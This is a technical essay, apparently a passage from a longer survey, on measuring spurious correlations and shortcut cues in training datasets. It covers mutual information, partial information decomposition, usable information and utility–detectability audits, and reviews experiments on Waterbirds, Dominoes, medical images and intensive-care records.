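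The usual defence of the faithfulness assumption is that exact cancellation is very unlikely, but a cue that nearly cancels can still score too low to stand out. If the first hospital had supplied 600 of the pictures instead of 500, the room would agree with the diagnosis 60% of the time and score 0.03 bits. That satisfies faithfulness, but the room would still be near the bottom of most rankings. Exact balance can also be deliberate, since a careful curator might choose equal numbers of sick and healthy patients from each room to stop the room from giving away the diagnosis.

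Faithfulness also allows the hospital's score of zero. The hospital neither affects pneumonia nor shares a cause with it, so the causal diagram implies that they are independent. Even with 600 and 400 pictures, the hospital scores exactly zero, although the room is nearly useless to a model that doesn't know the hospital. Assuming faithfulness therefore makes the first step of the argument hold for the room but not for the hospital.

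### Rare cues

Now take 10,000 X-rays, half of them positive, and suppose that 100 of them have a sticker in the corner. All 100 are positive. The sticker settles the diagnosis for 1% of the pictures and says almost nothing about the rest, so its score is

I(X;Y) = 1 − (0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.01 bits

A cue that agreed with the diagnosis in 56% of all X-rays would get the same score as the sticker. But a model that learned to label every X-ray with a sticker as positive would diagnose everyone as ill at a new hospital that put stickers on all its X-rays.

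The pointwise score for "sticker" and "positive" is 1 bit, the maximum for two equally common labels, but mutual information also depends on how often a cue occurs. It cannot exceed the cue's entropy, which is only 0.08 bits for a cue present on 1% of the images. BiasSeeker might not score the sticker at all, because Wang and colleagues remove low-entropy fields before computing the ranking. They do this to avoid misleadingly high scores, but it also removes rare cues that a model could use.

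A rare cue can be harmful even though its mutual information with the label is close to zero. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that neural networks learned to associate a small pattern with a class when only a few training images of that class contained it. In two datasets of 60,000 images each, the number of images with the pattern ranged from 1 to 5,000. With ten equally common classes, a pattern on 20 of the 60,000 images would score about 0.001 bits out of a possible 3.32. On three images, it would score less than 0.0002 bits, and chance alone gives about 0.0001.

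Researchers have also studied weak cues less. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, object that recent work on the problem used settings where the spurious signal was much stronger than the core signal, and so easier to detect. Success on such datasets is weak evidence that a method would find a weak cue like the sticker.

Sorting by average information puts the sticker far down the list, even though its association with the label is easy to detect. A table of counts would show 100 positive pictures with the sticker and no negative ones. The association would also easily pass a significance test, since the probability of 100 positives in a row by chance is less than one in 10³⁰.

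### Cues that nobody recorded

The screen can only score cues that are recorded in a column of the dataset. In one collection of chest X-rays, many pictures of collapsed lungs also show the chest drain used to treat them. Networks trained on these pictures used the drain as a shortcut and did much worse on pictures without it. Annotators had marked the drains only in the validation and test sets, so a screen of the training set could not have scored them.

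The annotations in the other two sets wouldn't have been enough either, because they covered only patients with a collapsed lung. Computing mutual information also requires knowing how often the drain appears in everyone else. Without that, one can't tell whether a drain helps predict the diagnosis or is equally common in all patients.

The known methods for finding affected examples without naming the cue generally need a trained model. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, trains a classifier until it fits the data and then alters each training image slightly. Predictions for images that follow the spurious pattern are fairly robust because those images share a common rule. Predicted labels change much more often for the exceptions, which the model has had to fit one by one.

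Kumar tested this on Waterbirds, the dataset of waterbird and landbird photographs. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the model handles worst. Rebalancing the training data with the detected images raised it from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true bird and background labels. The method therefore recovered most of the benefit of knowing the cue, but it only identifies images, so someone still has to look at them to work out what they have in common.

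### Cues that repeat a core feature

Suppose that a white patch on the lung and a hospital's metal token each agree with the diagnosis for 90% of the X-rays. Each scores 0.53 bits, whether the token appears on exactly the X-rays that have a patch or its errors are independent of the patch's. In the first case, the token adds nothing to the patch. In the second, it adds 0.21 bits, because two signs with independent errors give more information about the diagnosis than one.

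The token in the first case can still be a shortcut even though it adds nothing to the patch. A model could reach the same training accuracy with either one, and nothing in the dataset favors the patch. A post on the forum LessWrong, *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, uses an extreme version of this case. The training texts are either Spanish code or English prose, so language and type of text each carry one bit and neither adds anything to the other. Finding out which of them a classifier has learned requires testing it on Spanish prose and English code, because the training data can't separate the two.

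Feature selection methods that penalise overlap, such as Battiti's, are therefore risky as screens. If the patch has already been chosen, the penalty lowers the token's rank. That is sensible when the goal is a compact set of inputs, but in a search for shortcuts it hides a cue that a model could use instead of the patch.

Overlap also makes it hard to say how much of a prediction is spurious. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) studies models that judge the quality of work such as stories. It uses regression to remove the part of each model's score that spurious variables, such as length, can predict. But a longer story can also be a better one, so this removes some real quality too. The paper therefore treats the corrected results as lower bounds.

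### Partial information decomposition

Partial information decomposition (PID) splits the information that two sources provide about a label into what each provides alone, what they share and what they provide only together. Halder, Hamman and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition*, apply it to a core feature F, such as the bird in a photograph, and a spurious feature B, such as the background:

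I(Y;F,B) = Uni(Y:F|B) + Uni(Y:B|F) + Red(Y:F,B) + Syn(Y:F,B)

The first two terms are unique information, which only one of the features provides. Redundant information is available from either feature, and synergistic information requires both. None of the terms can be negative. The ordinary score of each feature is the sum of its unique information and the redundant information:

I(Y;F) = Uni(Y:F|B) + Red(Y:F,B)

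I(Y;B) = Uni(Y:B|F) + Red(Y:F,B)

A ranking of single cues therefore leaves out synergy and counts redundant information once for each feature. Conditional mutual information mixes two of the terms, as Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, also note:

I(Y;B|F) = Uni(Y:B|F) + Syn(Y:F,B)

These equations don't determine the four terms, because the last one follows from the others. That leaves three equations for four unknowns, so one of the terms needs its own definition. Halder and colleagues use a definition of unique information that Bertschinger and colleagues published in 2014:

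Uni(Y:B|F) = min I_Q(Y;B|F), over all Q with Q(Y,F) = P(Y,F) and Q(Y,B) = P(Y,B)

Here P is the actual distribution and Q is a hypothetical one. Q has the same tables as P for label against core feature and label against spurious feature, but the two features can occur together differently. B's unique information is the least information about the label that B adds to F under any such Q.

For example, if the patch and the token each agree with the diagnosis 90% of the time, one can rearrange the data so that they always occur together. The token then adds nothing to the patch, so it has no unique information, even if the two cues make unrelated errors in the real data. The table shows this case and some others, in bits.

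| Two features | Joint | Unique to first | Unique to second | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (90%) and token (90%), same errors | 0.53 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Patch (90%) and token (90%), unrelated errors | 0.74 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Patch (80%) and token (90%), unrelated errors | 0.64 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Room and hospital | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the third row, the weaker patch has no unique information because adding noise to the token can reproduce the patch's relation to the diagnosis. Reversing the token's value in a random eighth of the pictures would make it agree with the diagnosis 80% of the time, just as the patch does. The token is therefore Blackwell sufficient with respect to the patch. Halder and colleagues prove that one feature's unique information is zero exactly when the other feature is sufficient in this sense. They argue that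 a spurious feature with unique information is indispensable for predicting the label, which pushes a model towards using it.

Other definitions are also reasonable. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) explains that the general framework leaves the measure of redundancy open, and a 2026 review, *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, is devoted to the properties of the rival measures. One simple measure sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two features' scores, so it can be positive even when the features are independent. Suppose a label has four equally common classes: old horror, new horror, old family and new family films. Poster brightness reveals the genre, typeface reveals the age, and the two are independent. Bertschinger and colleagues' definition gives each feature 1 bit of unique information, while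 the simple measure gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy. Anyone who reports a decomposition should therefore name the definition used.

### Measuring a dataset's spuriousness before training

Halder and colleagues propose measuring how spurious a dataset is by Uni(Y:B|F), the unique information in the spurious feature. This measure can't exceed the spurious feature's ordinary score. Adding spurious features never lowers it, and adding core features never raises it.

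To calculate the decomposition for photographs, the researchers first separate the bird from the background in each picture. They then use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and tries to reconstruct it, to sort the birds and the backgrounds into clusters. They count how often each combination of bird cluster, background cluster and label occurs, and a standard software package computes the decomposition from those counts.

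They applied this to Waterbirds and to two versions of Dominoes, a synthetic dataset in which each image has a handwritten zero or one above a car or a truck. The vehicle is the label and the digit is the spurious feature. They reduced the association between label and spurious feature in three ways. Balancing gives all four combinations of the two equal weight. The other two methods mix a pair of backgrounds, either by adding one on top of the other or by joining half of each. They then fine-tuned an image classifier on each version and measured its worst-group accuracy, which they define as accuracy on the combination with the fewest training images.

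| Dataset | Version | Unique background information (bits) | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Original | 0.167 | 29.75% |
| Waterbirds | Balanced | 0.0001 | 86.60% |
| Waterbirds | Backgrounds added | 0.0001 | 89.88% |
| Waterbirds | Backgrounds joined | 0.0001 | 92.99% |
| Dominoes 1.0 | Original | 0.173 | 90.73% |
| Dominoes 1.0 | Balanced | 0.0002 | 91.42% |
| Dominoes 2.0 | Original | 0.562 | 79.79% |
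| Dominoes 2.0 | Balanced | 0.246 | 86.94% |
| Dominoes 2.0 | Backgrounds added | 0.00001 | 85.51% |

Within Waterbirds, the measure works as intended. Balancing removed almost all the unique background information, and worst-group accuracy nearly tripled. Halder and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which accuracy falls as unique background information rises.

The evidence for the trade-off is much weaker across datasets. The original Waterbirds and Dominoes 1.0 have nearly the same amount of unique background information, but their worst-group accuracies are 30% and 91%. Within Dominoes 2.0, the balanced version has far more unique background information than the version with added backgrounds, yet its accuracy is slightly higher. A value of 0.17 bits therefore doesn't predict how badly a classifier will do. The training procedure matters too, since Kumar started from a worst-group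 accuracy of 57.3% on Waterbirds, almost twice the 30% in the table.

#### The estimator barely sees the bird

The bird defines the label in Waterbirds, so it carries all the information about the label. With 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds in the training set, that is 0.78 bits, the entropy of the label. But according to the estimates, the bird carries only about 0.006 bits, less than 1% of the true value, and nearly all of that is redundant with the background.

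The estimate for the background is also too low, but not by nearly as much. Only 56 of the waterbirds are in front of land, and 184 of the landbirds are in front of water. From these counts, the type of background carries 0.54 bits about the bird type, but the estimator gives 0.17.

This is probably because the clusters don't correspond to kinds of bird. An autoencoder learns to reconstruct pictures, so it keeps the features that matter most for reconstruction, perhaps colour, size and pose. The shape of a beak or a foot may be essential for telling a waterbird from a landbird but makes little difference to the reconstruction. The results suggest that the compression loses information about the type of bird, although Halder and colleagues expect it to lose little information because the autoencoder can rebuild the image. On the balanced dataset, the estimated information from the bird is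 still only 0.012 bits out of 1, yet the classifier trained on that dataset correctly identified 86.6% of the waterbirds in front of land.

Dominoes 1.0 supports the same conclusion. The digit agrees with the vehicle in 75% of the training images, so it carries 0.189 bits about the label, and the estimate is 0.188. The vehicle carries the full bit, but its estimate is 0.015. The method seems to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones very well, but hardly distinguishes cars from trucks.

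If the bird in a Waterbirds image determines the label, the background adds nothing once the bird is known, so I(Y;B|F) is zero. Unique information can't exceed I(Y;B|F), so the true value of Uni(Y:B|F) is also zero, however strongly the background and label are correlated. The estimate is 0.167 bits only because the estimator fails to recognise the birds. A better bird encoder would make the same photographs look less spurious.

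The estimate may still be useful. If crude clusters of backgrounds predict the label far better than crude clusters of birds, the background is probably easier to learn, and a classifier might well learn it first. But used this way, the estimate measures how accessible the two kinds of information are to a particular autoencoder, so it depends on the autoencoder as well as the dataset.

Some of the errors are overestimates. The group counts for the original Dominoes 2.0 imply that the digit carries about 0.25 bits, but the estimates add up to 0.59. In a fully balanced version, the digit should carry no information, but the estimate is 0.26 bits. Halder and colleagues acknowledge that small changes to a dataset can greatly affect the values. On Waterbirds, the autoencoder trains for up to 200 passes through the data, although they present the method as a way to avoid training a model for hours.

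#### The later version

Unique information has a further weakness as a measure of spuriousness: it is zero for a token that always appears with the white patch, although a model could rely entirely on the token. In *Towards Formalizing Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition*, Halder, Hamman and colleagues (2025) use all four terms to distinguish whether the best classifier for the dataset needs the core feature, needs the spurious feature, could use either, or needs both together. Either feature suffices in the example of the token and the patch, and both are necessary in the example of the room and the hospital.

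They also used small examples and counterexamples to check what several candidate measures captured and missed, and used the decomposition to construct a new measure of spuriousness. They then tested it on six benchmark datasets, compared with three in the 2024 experiments. The measure, calculated before training, agreed with worst-group accuracy and similar results obtained afterwards. This is better evidence that such a measure can give an early warning, although agreement on benchmarks doesn't by itself provide a threshold for a new dataset.

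#### The split between core and spurious features

Before using the decomposition, the user has to specify which features are core and which are spurious. Halder and colleagues list this among the limitations of the 2024 method, since the split isn't always straightforward. The mathematics treats the two sources identically, so swapping the names of bird and background would leave the values of the four terms unchanged, but the number that had measured spuriousness would now measure how much the core feature contributes.

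## Does a high score predict that a trained model will use the cue?

A screen scores the recorded value of a cue, such as a column giving the year a clinic took each photograph. The classifier usually gets only the photograph, so it can't use the year unless the year leaves a trace in the image, however high the score. Even then, the classifier may learn some of the many other cues in the image instead. Predicting whether a trained model will use a cue therefore also requires knowing whether the input contains the cue and how easily a model can extract it.

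### Usable information

Mutual information doesn't measure how difficult a cue is to learn. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, point out that encrypting an input without loss leaves its mutual information with the label unchanged. If a hospital encrypted all its X-rays with the same key, the files would still carry all their information about pneumonia, because anyone with the key could restore the pictures, but an ordinary classifier would learn practically nothing from them.

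*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) proposes a measure that counts only what a given class of models can extract. Call this class V. It could contain all logistic regressions, for instance, or all networks with a certain architecture. The definition resembles that of mutual information:

H_V(Y|X) = min over f in V of E[ −log₂ f[X](Y) ]

H_V(Y) = min over f in V of E[ −log₂ f[∅](Y) ]

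I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

Here f[x](y) is the probability that model f assigns to label y after seeing input x, and ∅ is a blank input. Usable information is how much, in bits, the input improves the predictions of the best model in the class.

In the X-ray example from the previous section, room and hospital together determine the diagnosis, so they carry 1 bit of mutual information about it. A logistic regression adds a separate contribution from each, and the best it can do is give every patient a 50% chance of pneumonia. The usable information is therefore zero for logistic regressions, while a decision tree with two levels can use the whole bit.

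If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes. Otherwise, it isn't symmetric, since predicting Y from X may be easier than predicting X from Y. Processing an input can also increase usable information, though it can never increase mutual information. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that processing creates no new information and only makes the existing information easier to use. In the example, a new column stating whether exactly one of "first hospital" and "room 2" is true would give the logistic regression the full bit. Resizing the images or starting from a different pre-trained network could also change which cues are usable, but a ranking computed from the metadata would stay the same.

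Murali and colleagues used this method to measure the effect of a real shortcut, the chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs. They built two datasets with the same healthy patients. Every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain in one dataset, and none did in the other. The uncertainty remaining after a network processed the image was 0.117 with the drains and 0.232 without them, so the drains about halved it.

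The drawback is that somebody has to train a model to find out how much information is usable. A table of counts isn't enough.

### Utility and detectability

Pavlak and colleagues addressed the same concern with an audit that gives every recorded attribute two scores. Drenkow and colleagues later extended it from images to text and tables and called it G-AUDIT (Generalized Attribute Utility and Detectability-Induced bias Testing). Utility is the mutual information between the attribute A and the label Y, which is what an ordinary screen measures. Detectability is how well one can recover the attribute from the input X that the classifier will see. Both scores are adjusted for chance and rescaled, so they are not in bits.

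An attribute with high utility and high detectability is a candidate shortcut. If either score is close to zero, the attribute is less of a concern, at least by itself. Features that belong to the task can also score high on both, and Drenkow and colleagues leave it to experts to distinguish them from shortcuts.

Measuring detectability takes these steps:

1. Divide the dataset into several parts, typically three.
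2. Train a network on all parts but one to predict the attribute from the input.
3. Let it predict the attribute for the part it hasn't seen.
4. Repeat this for each part, so that every example has a prediction Â.
5. Compute the mutual information between A and Â.

All of this can happen before training the classifier for the actual task, but it is far more work than counting. With just seven attributes and three parts, it requires training 21 networks.

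#### When to condition on the label

A network can sometimes predict an attribute that isn't visible in the image. Suppose one clinic treats mostly malignant lesions and another mostly benign ones. A network can then predict the clinic from whether the lesion looks malignant, even if the two clinics' photographs are otherwise indistinguishable.

Pavlak and colleagues demonstrated this with an "invisible artifact". They left images of skin lesions unchanged and labelled them for an artefact that didn't exist, using labels that correlated with the diagnosis. When the correlation was reasonably strong, networks predicted the artefact labels well above chance. But the mutual information between the labels and the predictions among images with the same diagnosis, I(A;Â|Y), was indistinguishable from zero.

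Conditioning on the label could in principle hide visible artefacts, so they also added progressively fainter noise to some images. Conditional detectability was almost perfect when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05. When the standard deviation was 0.01, detectability was only 0.05, but still higher than in all the shuffled comparisons. At a standard deviation of 0.001, the networks couldn't detect the noise, with or without conditioning.

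Drenkow and colleagues condition differently, by training a separate network for each value of the label. Each network is trained on only malignant or only benign lesions, so it can't use the difference between them. This doubles the number of networks for a two-way label, and a new task on the same images needs new networks, although Drenkow and colleagues describe the attribute predictions as reusable.

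Conditioning on the label is right when the label influences the input, as a disease changes the appearance of the skin, but wrong when the input determines the label, as when annotators classify a text. In the second case, the label may be a common effect of the text and the attribute, and conditioning on it would create an association between them, as hospital admission did between broken legs and pneumonia. One therefore has to know or assume the direction of influence before computing the score. If the direction is unclear, one can compute the score with and without conditioning and see whether the results differ.

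#### Do the two scores predict harm?

Pavlak and colleagues tested this by adding artefacts to images from HAM10000, a skin-lesion dataset from two sites. In the first test, they applied strong JPEG compression to 1,000 images, choosing malignant lesions more often than benign ones. They then tested the trained classifiers on images where every benign lesion had the compression and no malignant one did. As the utility of the compression increased, performance fell rapidly to below chance.

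They then tried 36 combinations of artefact and association strength. The audit identified the artefact as visible in 32 of them. The other four all involved very mild compression, which had almost no effect on the classifiers either.

Among artefacts with the same utility, the more detectable ones usually did more damage. Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree, was between 0.72 and 0.80 at the different levels of utility. Ignoring ties, the more detectable artefact caused the larger loss in 86% to 90% of pairs. An ordinary screen would have given all the artefacts at one level the same score. This is good evidence for adding detectability to the screen, although the researchers created the artefacts themselves and each affected the images in a fairly simple way.

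### What the audits found in medical data

#### Skin lesions

Drenkow and colleagues audited ISIC 2019, which has 25,331 training images of skin lesions, for the task of separating malignant from benign ones.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Anatomical location | 0.012 | 0.169 |
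| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Year, height and width score high on both utility and detectability. Height and width are detectable even though the researchers had resized and cropped every image to the same format, so the original size must have left other traces, perhaps because it correlates with the camera used. Age, which is medically relevant, has nearly as much utility as these three but is much harder to detect from a photograph of a lesion. Skin colour is fairly detectable but carries no information about malignancy in this dataset, so using it as a cue would not help a classifier predict the diagnosis. The classifier may still make more errors on some skin colours than on others.

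The utilities need careful interpretation because their adjustment for chance comes from the same research as AMI, which can rank attributes with many values too low. This could affect the comparison between age, which has 18 classes here, and sex, which has two. The researchers also left out images with missing attributes, although a missing value can identify a clinic.

Low detectability is limited evidence because it may reflect a weak predictor. Drenkow and colleagues also trained a classifier for malignancy, froze it, and replaced its last layer with a new one that had to predict an attribute. This worked better for all seven attributes than networks trained specifically to predict them. The gap was largest for anatomical location, with a macro-F1 of 0.62 compared with 0.29. The malignancy classifier was a more powerful network, which probably explains part of the difference. Direct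 prediction was not an upper bound on detectability in this comparison, although Pavlak and colleagues describe it as a strong one. A better predictor might have found more of the age and location information too.

In HAM10000, Pavlak and colleagues were most concerned about the data source, followed by skin colour, rulers and pen marks. ICT Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes a skin cancer dataset with the same problem as the hospital tokens. Its images came from a clinic for high-risk patients and a general practice. The two used different cameras, and one regularly placed rulers next to lesions to track their growth. Neither the camera nor the ruler would help a model classify a photograph from a patient's phone.

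#### Stigmatising language in medical records

The second dataset contains 5,201 short passages from medical records. Each has a keyword such as "claims" or "refused" with ten words on either side, and a classifier has to judge how the passage portrays the patient. The three tasks cover the patient's credibility, compliance with medical advice, and appearance or demeanour. The recorded attributes are race, sex and clinical specialty.

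Specialty had a higher utility than race or sex for the compliance and appearance tasks. This agrees with earlier work on the same records, which found that classifiers for these tasks probably didn't encode race or sex beyond what specialty could explain. But a classifier that relies on specialty can still treat groups differently, because all the patients in obstetrics and gynaecology were female and about 95% of those in paediatrics were Black.

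In the credibility task, all three attributes had low utility, but sex had the highest detectability of any attribute in the three tasks. It was also the only demographic attribute that the earlier work recovered from the trained classifiers at above-baseline accuracy. So here a model encoded an attribute that was easy to detect, even though it carried little information about the label. The direction between text and label was ambiguous, but conditioning made little difference to the results.

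#### Intensive care

The third audit covers 34,386 intensive-care records, each with 40 features, used to predict whether the patient died. Many of the most detectable attributes were indicators that a value was missing. A missing temperature, for example, appears in the input as a negative placeholder, so any model can find it. Ventilator use and the use of several drugs that support blood pressure were also highly detectable.

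Drenkow and colleagues compared each attribute's detectability with how well they could recover it from a trained mortality model, again by replacing the model's last layer. They measured detectability with six kinds of predictor, and the rank correlation ranged from 0.75 for XGBoost to 0.92 for decision trees and random forests. The ranking of attributes was similar whichever predictor they used, but the differences were large enough that they suggested using several.

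These correlations are high, but they concern what the model encodes, and a network can encode a patient's sex without using it to make predictions. Drenkow and colleagues also caution that some attribute information may be relevant to the task even in a balanced dataset. Tests that look for shortcuts in a model's internal representations can also raise false alarms. In *SHORTKIT-ML*, a toolkit that combines several such tests for medical images, three of the methods flagged every null dataset, even though these datasets contained no shortcuts. To show that a model uses a cue, one has to change the cue and check whether the predictions change, as in the masking experiments on network traffic.

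### How bad is the "worst case"?

A hospital can't tell from a utility of 0.05 how much harm to expect, so Drenkow and colleagues offer an optional calibration that converts utility into a possible loss of performance. They measure performance by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

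They start with an artificial yes/no attribute that always agrees with the label, then flip some of its values at random until it has the desired utility. They make it fully detectable by adding a watermark to the image, a token to the text or a column to the table. They train a classifier on these data and test it twice, once with the same association as in training and once with the attribute always pointing to the wrong label. The worst-case loss is the difference between the two AUCs.

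The estimated loss was about 0.2 for year, height and width in ISIC 2019, and it was as large for some of the intensive-care attributes. These losses are surprisingly large for such low utilities. With balanced labels, a yes/no cue with a utility of 0.05 agrees with the label only 63% of the time.

Even an ideal classifier can lose this much. Suppose a classifier weighs all its evidence correctly and would have an AUC of 0.90 without the cue. Adding a cue that agrees with the label 63% of the time raises its AUC to 0.91, but the AUC drops to 0.81 when the cue always points the wrong way. If the AUC without the cue is only 0.80, the drop is from 0.82 to 0.58. Both calculations assume that scores are normally distributed and that the cue is independent of the other evidence given the label. Cues with the same utility can therefore cause very different losses, depending on how hard the task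 is without them, so the calibration has to be redone for each dataset.

Drenkow and colleagues call the result an "approximate upper bound". The real loss is likely to be smaller in one respect, because associations rarely reverse completely. For example, a new clinic may use a camera the classifier has never seen, which is less harmful than one that is always associated with the wrong diagnosis. For a rough comparison, *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* (2024) found that the usual tests overestimated accuracy on data from elsewhere by 20% on average across 13 clinical datasets. That figure is for accuracy, so it can't be compared directly with a loss in AUC.

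In other respects the loss could be larger than the estimate, so it isn't a bound in the mathematical sense:

- The artificial attribute is one particular watermark. A real cue that affects the whole picture, such as the camera, might be easier for a network to learn even if both are fully detectable.
- Real cues can act together. Year, height and width may all reflect the same clinics, and a classifier that combines them might identify a clinic better than any one of them does.
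- The artificial attribute has two values. A camera model has many, and an adjusted utility of 0.05 can stand for more bits of information when there are more values.
- The original shortcuts are still in the data when the watermark is added, and the second test reverses only the watermark. Any loss from the other shortcuts is missing from the estimate.

It is most useful as a warning that a weak association can matter. A loss of 0.2 would be a good reason to investigate the year of collection, but a much smaller estimate wouldn't rule out the year as a shortcut.

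### Cues with the same score can have opposite effects

The clearest way to test whether a score predicts that a model will use a cue is to give several cues the same score and train a model on each. Murali and colleagues did this with several versions of Dominoes, in which each image has the core picture at the bottom and the spurious one on top. Both pictures always agreed with the label in training, so with two equally common labels, each carried exactly 1 bit of information about the label.

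The pictures varied in difficulty, which the researchers measured by prediction depth, the number of layers a network needs before its internal representation leads to the final answer. Handwritten zeros and ones had an average depth of 2.2, coats and dresses 3.9, two kinds of Japanese character 5, and aeroplanes and cars 6.8. The researchers then blanked out the top picture and measured how well a trained network did with the bottom one alone.

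| Spurious picture (top) | Core picture (bottom) | Accuracy with the core picture alone |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane or car | Coat or dress | 99.0% |
| Zero or one | Coat or dress | 50.8% |
| Aeroplane or car | Japanese character | 98.3% |
| Zero or one | Japanese character | 50.5% |
| Aeroplane or car | Zero or one | 99.5% |
| Japanese character, one kind with a white patch | Zero or one | 68.8% |

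When the spurious picture was harder than the core picture, the network barely used it. When the spurious picture was easier, the network mostly relied on it, and accuracy with the core picture alone usually fell to chance. The last row is less clear because results varied by about 20 points between runs, even though the white patch was by far the easiest cue, with a depth of 1.1.

Murali and colleagues conclude that a spurious feature hurts generalisation only if it is easier to learn than the core features, and they call the others benign. That conclusion may be too general. In Dominoes, the core picture always determines the label, so a network that has learned it can't improve its predictions by using a harder cue. In most medical datasets, the core features leave some uncertainty about the label, which a harder spurious cue could still reduce.

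How easy a cue is to learn also depends on the model. In another example, even digits had a white patch in the bottom left corner and odd digits had one in the bottom right. A fully connected network learned to use the patch's position, but a network that processes pieces of the image without regard to where they are couldn't, so the patch was harmless for it.

#### Breast scans

In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) did a similar experiment with real medical data. They used magnetic resonance scans from more than 900 patients with breast cancer, divided into slices with and without a tumour. For each of several recorded properties, they built a training set in which the property determined the label. For example, all the slices with a tumour came from Caucasian patients and all those without one came from Asian patients. The validation set had the same association, but the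 test set was a random selection of patients.

Every property therefore had the highest possible mutual information with the label. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

| Property tied to the label | Validation accuracy (cue present) | Test accuracy (association removed) |
|---|---|---|
| None (400 patients) | 75% and 76% | 77% and 81% |
| Type of surgery | 70% and 75% | 74% and 77% |
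| Ethnicity | 85% and 81% | 72% and 71% |
| Menopause | 85% and 71% | 71% and 69% |
| Magnetic field strength | 99% and 99% | 52% and 55% |
| Vertical orientation | 100% and 100% | 52% and 52% |

The models relied entirely on the shortcut when it was field strength or orientation. Won and colleagues repeated these two experiments ten times with different patients, and each time validation accuracy reached about 100% within a few epochs while test accuracy stayed around 50%.

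The type of surgery had almost no effect. A network that could identify it from the scan would have scored 100% on the validation set, but neither ResNet-50 nor the transformer did better there than when trained without a planted cue. This is plausible because the scans were taken before surgery, so they could show at most the reasons for choosing it. Ethnicity and menopause had intermediate effects. With menopause as the cue, ResNet-50 scored 14 points higher on the validation set than on the test set, while the gap for the transformer was only 2 points. Some of the lower test scores may be due to smaller training sets. The menopause set had 10,488 images, compared with 19,252 in the set without a planted cue.

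Won and colleagues say people can't tell by eye whether a scan came from a 1.5-tesla or 3-tesla machine, but both networks could. So asking a radiologist whether a cue is visible can't replace training an attribute predictor. Orientation is a different kind of cue because the researchers introduced it themselves by flipping images.

Won and colleagues got results that fit the idea behind G-AUDIT, but they didn't calculate its detectability score, so their experiment didn't test whether the score would have predicted those results.

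### Predictivity and availability

The cues in these experiments were perfectly informative. A harder case for a mutual information ranking is a network that relies on a shortcut even though the core feature is more informative. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) studied this case in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* by separating a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it).

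The data were generated from two numerical features, a core feature and a shortcut. The sign of the core feature gave the right label 90% of the time, and the sign of the shortcut did so no more often. Both features were spread over a 100-dimensional input, and the shortcut was made more available by multiplying its part of the input by a constant. This scaling doesn't change the shortcut's mutual information with the label.

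When two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the one that was amplified in the input. With enough amplification, they could favour that feature even when it was less predictive. In one setting that produced this bias, the shortcut was right 85% of the time and was 64 times as strong in the input as the core feature. The sign of the core feature carries 0.53 bits about the label and the sign of the shortcut carries 0.39, so ranking them by mutual information would put the core feature first, even though the network favoured the shortcut.

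Some reliance on the shortcut is reasonable, because the two features together predict the label better than either does alone. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than the best possible classifier would. Linear models showed little excess reliance. A single hidden layer with a nonlinear activation function was enough to produce it, and deeper networks showed more.

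The effect also occurred in images. Each image contained a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label, and the circle was the shortcut. Making the circle larger increased a ResNet-18's reliance on it. When the circle was four times as available as the square, the network was biased towards the circle even though it was less predictive of the label. This may be one reason classifiers so often rely on backgrounds, which usually cover more of a picture than the object does. A metadata column that only names the background does not record its size.

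### Which cues do networks learn first?

More recent theory tries to explain the preference. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, use the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of how training on one example changes a network's output on others. The kernel splits what the network has to learn into separate directions, each with an eigenvalue λ. In a very wide network, the remaining error in a direction after training time t is proportional to

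e^(−ηλt)

where η is the learning rate. If one direction has ten times the eigenvalue of another, the network learns it ten times as fast. For linear networks, Lim and colleagues show that directions belonging to large clusters of examples have large eigenvalues. In a dataset where most waterbirds are in front of water, those pictures form such a cluster.

One might expect the slower features to catch up if training goes on for long enough. They don't catch up fully, because the examples within a cluster vary. In a simplified case, the final weight of a cluster's feature is

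w = πm / (s + πm²)

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from zero and s is the average variance within the clusters. Suppose that m and s are both 1. A cluster with 45% of the examples gets a weight of 0.31, and one with 5% gets 0.05. If the variance is only 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83, so the small cluster has nearly as much influence. Mutual information between a recorded cue and the label depends on neither m nor s.

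This is consistent with the finding that linear models had little bias, because Hermann and colleagues measured reliance beyond that of the best classifier, and the weights in this formula are the best ones for a linear network on the training distribution. A model can rely heavily on a shortcut because doing so reduces its average error.

The proofs apply to linear networks, and Lim and colleagues used experiments to extend the results to other networks. On datasets such as Waterbirds, they found that the shortcut predicted the true label less well than the core feature but was more closely aligned with the directions a network learns fastest.

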